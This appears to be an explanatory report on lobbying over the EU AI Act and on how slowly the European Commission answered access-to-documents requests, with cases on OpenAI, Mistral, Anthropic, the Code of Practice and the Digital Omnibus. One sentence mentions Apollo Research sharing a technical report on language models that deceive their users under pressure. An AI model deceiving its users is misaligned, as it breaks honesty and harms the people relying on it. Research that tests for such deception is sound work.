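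The claim is stronger when the final Act is compared with Parliament's position. Parliament wanted makers of all foundation models to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The final Act requires risk assessment and mitigation only for models with systemic risk, and it doesn't require outside experts. Companies also kept the right to judge for themselves whether a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules, which Parliament's own lawyers had criticised. But the Act is stricter on model makers than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no separate duties for general-purpose models.

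Where a company got what it wanted, others had asked for the same thing. The US government sent European policymakers suggested edits in August 2023, including weaker wording on the independence of experts. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They also argued in their paper that the risk lay in how AI was applied rather than in the technology. France had its own industry in mind. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was a co-founding adviser to the Paris start-up Mistral AI. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that the three governments' refusal to accept tighter rules deadlocked the talks on 10 November. Three large member states could do more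 to block the Act than any company, though companies had lobbied them too.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, also chose which documents to feature, and the requests behind its reports mostly concerned companies. A broader request shows that non-profits lobbied too. Henning (2023), in *Documents related to several meetings 05.-28.04*, asked for records of Vestager's and her cabinet's meetings with non-profits as well as Microsoft. The Commission released minutes of a meeting with the children's rights group 5Rights, and papers in which Creative Commons, the non-profit behind open copyright licences, commented on open-source software in the AI Act. The reports are therefore a poor guide to how the companies' papers compared with everything else officials received, though this doesn't cast doubt on the quotations from Google or Microsoft.

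### Mistral and later requests

After the political agreement, requesters turned to newer AI companies. Verheecke (2024), in *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*, obtained minutes of a meeting between Mistral and a member of Vestager's cabinet on 1 March 2024. Lawmakers had already settled the text, so the meeting could not have influenced it.

Politico's journalists requested more documents in *Meetings* (Gennet, 2024). They received minutes of meetings with the chipmaker Nvidia, BSA and Mistral, among others. The release also covers Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's follow-up correspondence included a technical report on language models that deceive their users under pressure. Clément Pouré then asked about three meetings Mistral had with commissioners or their staff in 2025, and received minutes of one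 and a briefing for another. The file names don't show what Mistral asked for.

The Commission was still releasing records of older meetings long after lawmakers had adopted the Act. In November 2024 Lisanne van Vucht, in *Google meeting 2023-05-24*, asked on behalf of the investigative outlet Follow the Money about a meeting between Google and Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market. This was presumably the meeting at which Pichai and Breton announced a voluntary AI pact. The Commission released a back-to-office report, a briefing and a letter that Google sent afterwards.

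### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they meet their duties. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, with about a thousand participants.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published a report accusing large technology companies of weakening the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. In June the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies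 the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) likewise argued that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access.

Industry was unhappy with the result too. When the final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, the trade association CCIA Europe said in *AI Act* (2025) that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign and said some measures went far beyond the Act. OpenAI and Mistral signed. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quotes OpenAI as saying it had argued for "greater simplification and harmonization" to help younger European companies.

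Meta's refusal makes it hard to call the Code a simple victory for the companies. They may still have weakened it, since the text could have become milder with each draft and still been stricter than Meta wanted. Comparing successive drafts with the companies' papers would give better evidence than either side's press statements.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission reopened the Act with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Campaigners were already requesting records of lobbying on "simplification", the Commission's term for reducing regulatory burdens. Olivier Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory requested records of 17 meetings between industry and the cabinet of Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, from January to April 2025. Microsoft took part in four, one of which covered data protection and "the role of AI, competitiveness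 and simplification".

Hoedeman eventually received 19 files, mostly redacted e-mails but also briefings for meetings with Apple and the trade association DigitalEurope. Many of the meetings concerned consumer or data protection law, so the list of meetings is better evidence of industry's access to McGrath's office than of a campaign to delay the AI Act.

Governments also wanted a delay. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked von der Leyen for a grace period in July 2025, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025). The standards and guidelines that companies would need to comply were not ready, and the Commission linked its proposed delay to them.

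The first political trilogue took place on 26 March 2026, and by 17 April the Council presidency had agreed most of the text with Parliament, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval on 29 June. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendments also ban AI practices that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

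The delay mainly helps companies that build or use high-risk applications, which Google and Microsoft had wanted to carry most of the Act's duties. It doesn't postpone model makers' duties under Articles 53 and 55, which have applied since August 2025.

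## How long did the Commission take, and what did it withhold?

The Commission had at most 30 working days to give a first answer to a request about AI Act lobbying. In two cases from 2023, DG CONNECT took about six months, by which time negotiators had almost finished the Act. The Commission's Secretariat-General answered another request in five weeks. Officials blacked out mostly names, but also some passages about companies' views and plans. They withheld some documents entirely, citing trade talks or merger investigations.

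### Three requests from 2023

| Step | OpenAI, case 2023/2602 | Contacts of three DG CONNECT units, case 2023/3057 | Six Vestager meetings, case 2023/3903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent | 4 May | 25 May | 5 July |
| First deadline | 30 May | 16 June | 27 July |
| Extended deadline | 20 June | 7 July | 18 August |
| Appeal sent | 26 September | 27 September | None |
| Extended deadline for the appeal | 10 November | 10 November | None |
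| Files released | After 10 November | By 13 November | 9 August, with more later |
| Attachments, including cover letters | 10 | 16 | 21, then 3 |

DG CONNECT told da Silva that it needed more time for her OpenAI request because of the large number of documents. It eventually released eight. When the extended deadline expired on 20 June, it promised an answer "as soon as possible". It then sent the same apology more than a dozen times, giving 20 July as the deadline, although the regulation allows only one extension. A technical fault probably caused the repeated messages, since Vranken received a similar run of identical acknowledgements in the Vestager case.

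On 11 August DG CONNECT assured da Silva that "the reply is about to come". She appealed more than six weeks later. The Secretariat-General extended its own deadline to 10 November and missed it too, blaming internal consultations.

TIME published its article on OpenAI's lobbying on 20 June, the day da Silva's extended deadline expired. The Commission had therefore already released records of OpenAI meetings to a journalist, presumably including some that she had requested. The need to review sensitive material is a poor explanation for withholding those records from her for another five months.

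Vranken's request was much broader. He asked for all documents and correspondence about the AI Act between three DG CONNECT units and outside organisations since January 2023. When DG CONNECT asked him to narrow the request, he specified that he meant only external organisations, which changed little, and asked officials to send documents as they cleared them. They sent nothing until after his appeal, and he said they had ignored his reminders of 24 August and 13 September. A request this broad takes time, but da Silva's request about one company took at least as long.

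If DG CONNECT had met its extended deadlines, da Silva would have received her files six days after Parliament adopted its position, and Vranken would have received his in early July. Instead, both appeals were pending during some of the busiest weeks of the negotiations. Agence Europe's *More and more technical meetings to try to make progress* reported that negotiators planned seven technical meetings between 6 October and the trilogue of 25 October. Vranken's files arrived less than four weeks before the political agreement. Da Silva could have appealed in June, and a final answer would then have been legally due by early August.

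In both cases DG CONNECT sent the files itself, and the Secretariat-General then sent a separate message. This fits a practice described in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the time the European Commission takes to deal with requests* (2023). When someone appeals because the first reply is late, the Commission cancels the appeal and treats its late answer as an initial decision. A requester who objects to the redactions must then appeal again, with a new deadline.

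The Commission argued that this preserves the requester's right to a two-stage review. The Ombudsman, then Emily O'Reilly, thought it conflicted with the regulation, which lets people go to court or to her office once the appeal deadline has passed. The Commission did not tell requesters about this option.

### Why was the Vestager request quicker?

Vranken gave the date and participants of each of the six meetings, so officials knew what to look for. A directorate of the Secretariat-General, not DG CONNECT, handled the request. Officials had probably already done some of the work, because Henning had asked four weeks earlier for the records of Vestager's 31 May meeting with OpenAI, and the five documents he received also appear in Vranken's release.

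Other cases suggest that the department mattered more than how precise the request was. *2023-10-04 Google Meeting* (van Vucht, December 2024) requested records of one meeting between Google and two of Breton's advisers. DG CONNECT extended the deadline to 11 February 2025, missed it, and then released a single back-to-office report. It also missed the extended deadline for *Documents related to two meetings 04. & 19.07* (Henning, 2023), which concerned meetings Breton's cabinet held with Cisco and Stability AI.

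The Secretariat-General was usually faster. It sent Verheecke the minutes of the Mistral meeting without asking for an extension. On 31 August 2023, Vranken requested documents on ten more meetings with Vestager's cabinet. He had about 40 documents by 25 October, despite what officials called technical problems.

But it could also be late. *Documents related to several meetings 22.-27.06* (Henning, 2023) asked about several meetings with Vestager or her cabinet. The Commission began counting its response time 13 days after Henning sent the request, because it first wanted his postal address. It then missed the extended deadline, saying that officials had to examine "large files". These are only a few cases, and DG CONNECT may have had more people to consult because it was in charge of the law.

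The Commission's quick answer to Vranken covered OpenAI's May meeting instead of the March meeting he had asked about. Officials may have confused the dates, especially if they already had the May files from Henning's request. Vranken noticed because he had listed the meetings himself. Someone who had asked for "all meetings with OpenAI" could easily have missed that the March meeting was absent.

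### What did officials black out?

Many of the files released to Vranken and Henning have "Redacted" in the filename. Redacting names and contact details rarely hides which company took part in a meeting, but it can make individual lobbyists harder to track across meetings.

The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to disclose personal data of interest representatives* (2024) concerns a request for documents about lobbying by the Tony Blair Institute. The Commission refused to name the lobbyists at a high-level meeting. The Ombudsman closed the case in February 2025 without further inquiries, but suggested an improvement.

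The Commission also released some personal data by mistake. It was in one of the files that Vranken received on 9 August 2023, about a meeting with the communications company Twilio. The AsktheEU.org team replaced the file with a corrected version on 3 July 2024, almost eleven months later. The original had presumably been online for most of that time.

The same release includes two sets of minutes with the same registration number. One file name contains "CONFIDENTIAL", the other contains "NON CONFIDENTIAL", and both contain "Redacted". The Commission released part of the confidential version. The file names do not identify the meeting, but it was probably Vestager's meeting with Google on 24 May 2023, because the release has separate minutes for the other companies.

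### Are a company's views a commercial secret?

The exception for commercial interests is more contentious, because officials have applied it to what companies say when they lobby. On 6 March 2024, in *Meeting Director-General Vioala and Anthropic*, Vranken requested records of a meeting between Roberto Viola, head of DG CONNECT, and a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot. DG CONNECT extended its deadline once, then released a redacted document. In its reply letter, which Vranken quotes, it said the hidden passages contained information about the company's "activities, views, positions, business strategies and other commercial interests".

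Vranken appealed on 24 April. He accepted the privacy redactions but argued that DG CONNECT had mostly copied the wording of the exception without showing any specific harm. He also argued that the public interest should outweigh the company's interests. According to the parts he could read, the meeting had covered AI safety and how to prevent people from misusing Claude in elections.

The Secretariat-General extended its deadline to 10 June and missed it. When Vranken asked for an update, it blamed a "very high volume of requests" and refused to commit to a date. He sent another reminder in October, more than five months after his appeal. The site's page on his requests, *Bram Vranken*, still listed the case as "long overdue" in January 2026. The site shows no decision, although he could have received one by another route.

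Vranken's objection is strong. A business strategy may well be a commercial secret, but most lobbying meetings consist entirely of a company's "views" and "positions" on a law. If these count as commercial interests, the exception could cover almost any lobbying record.

Viola gave similar reasons on 6 May 2025 when he refused an Irish Times request for letters from technology executives to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who took over digital policy in December 2024. He said the letters contained information about the companies' positions and views, and releasing them could "undermine their commercial interests".

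The Commission released the documents to The Irish Times on appeal, a year after the original request. *The European Commission does not want you to read this article*, the newspaper's report, does not mention AsktheEU.org, so the newspaper may have used another channel. The passages it quotes are not very sensitive. Nick Clegg, then Meta's top lobbyist, complained that "regulatory delays" meant Europeans got AI technology later than others. Kent Walker of Google mentioned the company's investment in a Finnish data centre, and Amazon said it was "deeply committed to Europe". Anthropic's redacted passages may be more sensitive, but the Irish Times case is a good reason not to accept the Commission's first answer without question.

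The competition department cited a different exception when it refused a Bloomberg journalist's request. Stolton (2023), in *Open AI / Chat GPT*, asked for any document that mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT. The department withheld everything on two grounds, one of which was protecting "the Commission's merger investigations". Stolton objected that the Commission's public list of merger cases included none involving OpenAI. Officials can look into a deal before opening a formal case, so the list doesn't prove that no inquiry existed. But a refusal of every document needs a better explanation than the one he quoted. He appealed on 18 July, the Commission registered the appeal on 28 August, and he later complained that the answer was long overdue.

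### The trade department's documents

A non-governmental organisation had more success after going to the European Ombudsman. In April 2023 it asked for all documents on the AI Act that the Commission's trade department had sent or received since April 2021. It got no answer to this request or to its appeal in June, so it complained to the Ombudsman in August. The Commission replied on 28 August, according to the Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024).

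The trade department had found 14 documents. It released three in full and seven with only personal data blacked out. It withheld two entirely and parts of two others, mainly to protect international relations. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access* (2024) sets out the Commission's reasons. The EU was negotiating rules on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization and on digital trade with individual countries, including on data flows with Japan, and the Commission feared that releasing the withheld material would help the other side. It said it could not explain further without revealing the content.

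The organisation complained again in February 2024. It wanted to know whether the EU was putting trade negotiations ahead of its own lawmaking. The Ombudsman's staff inspected the four documents and met Commission officials, who said they would give wider access "given the passage of time". By then, the Act had been adopted and some of the trade talks had ended. The Commission issued its new decision in September 2024, 17 months after the request, and still withheld some passages.

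The Ombudsman closed the case as settled in November and found no "manifest error" in how the Commission had used the exception. This test is lenient because EU institutions have wide discretion over international relations, so the finding doesn't show that the first refusal was right. The organisation could not read the documents while it still had a chance to influence the Act. The Ombudsman's decision names neither the organisation nor the channel it used, so it is unclear whether the request went through AsktheEU.org.

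### Records the Commission said it did not hold

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory used AsktheEU.org to request the affiliations of the experts writing technical standards for the AI Act, and the agendas and minutes of one of their working groups. The experts sit on a committee run by two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Their work matters because the Act presumes that companies following the finished standards comply with the requirements those standards cover.

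DG CONNECT replied on 28 August 2025 that it "does not receive agendas and minutes directly" and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The group did not appeal, but it complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy of the process.

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee. They attend plenary and working group meetings, advise on the law and review drafts. Officials can attend meetings without keeping the minutes, so this does not contradict DG CONNECT's answer. But the answer is less satisfying because the officials presumably know who many of the experts work for.

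The inquiry was still open in the spring of 2026. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor, thanked the Commission for supplying documents, including some it had obtained from the standards bodies. She asked for a meeting by 16 June on whether the Commission could require more openness from those bodies. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished standards, but it had not decided whether this also applies to minutes and lists of participants.

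### How common are delays?

The AI Act cases fit a wider pattern. In a 2023 decision, European Ombudsman Emily O'Reilly found that the Commission had been late with about 16% of initial applications in 2021 and 85% of appeals. More than 60% of appeals took over 60 working days, twice the legal maximum. She called these delays maladministration and reported them to the European Parliament. Her office opened 13 inquiries into Commission delays in 2020 and 54 in the first eight and a half months of 2023. The Brussels Times' *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays* reports that Parliament unanimously backed her findings in March 2024.

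In April 2025, nearly a hundred journalists who cover the EU wrote to the responsible commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, to complain about "systemic" slowness. They also accused the Commission of using the exceptions too broadly, without evidence of harm. According to Agence Europe's *Approximately one hundred journalists criticise excessively slow procedures for access* (2025), they cited Ombudsman statistics showing that over 60% of replies missed a two-week deadline. This looks like a garbled version of O'Reilly's figure, which covered only appeals and counted those that took more than 60 working days. Her figure for late first replies was much lower, and the deadline is three weeks, not two. The complaint is reasonable, but the 60% figure should not be used for requests in general.

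### The Commission's defence

The Commission blames delays on the number and complexity of requests. It also told O'Reilly that her criticism mainly concerned appeals, which made up only 4% of requests in 2021 and 5% in 2022. The European Commission's annual figures support the argument about volume for appeals but not for first requests:

| Year | Initial applications | Appeals | Replies to appeals |
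|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,420 | 355 | 297 |
| 2022 | 7,410 | 418 | 398 |
| 2023 | 7,274 | 599 | 593 |
| 2024 | 6,938 | 641 | 514 |
| 2025 | 6,434 | 697 | 681 |

In 2024, when Vranken was waiting for an answer on Anthropic, the Commission received 127 more appeals than it answered, so a growing backlog is a plausible reason for that delay. But initial applications were already falling in 2023, when DG CONNECT was late with the OpenAI request, although individual requests may have become more complex, as the Commission says. The Commission also caused some of the growth in appeals, because da Silva and Vranken had to appeal just to get a first answer.

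Officials often attribute delays to consultations with other departments or with the companies that wrote the documents. O'Reilly recommended starting these consultations soon after a request is registered. The Commission replied that its staff guidance already covered this, but she said her inquiries showed otherwise. In several AI cases, DG CONNECT did not say that it needed to consult others until the day its first deadline expired.

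A Commission spokesman told The Irish Times that the institution receives about 700 requests a year and releases documents in nearly 80% of cases. The figure of 700 is far too low for requests. It may refer to appeals, of which there were 697 in 2025, or be a slip for 7,000, which is close to the number of initial applications in 2024. The 80% figure is roughly right for first replies in 2025, when the Commission gave at least some access to 77.2% of the documents. But almost two-thirds of those documents had redactions, and the figure doesn't reflect how long people waited.

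The European Commission also points out that the Ombudsman found maladministration in only eight of the 104 access cases she closed in 2025. This figure probably understates the problem, because a case can end without such a finding when the Commission gives way during the inquiry, as it did over the trade documents. The General Court, by contrast, ruled at least partly against the Commission in five of the six judgments it issued in 2025 on access to Commission documents. Few disputes reach the court, though, so those judgments are weak evidence of how the Commission handles the thousands of ordinary requests.
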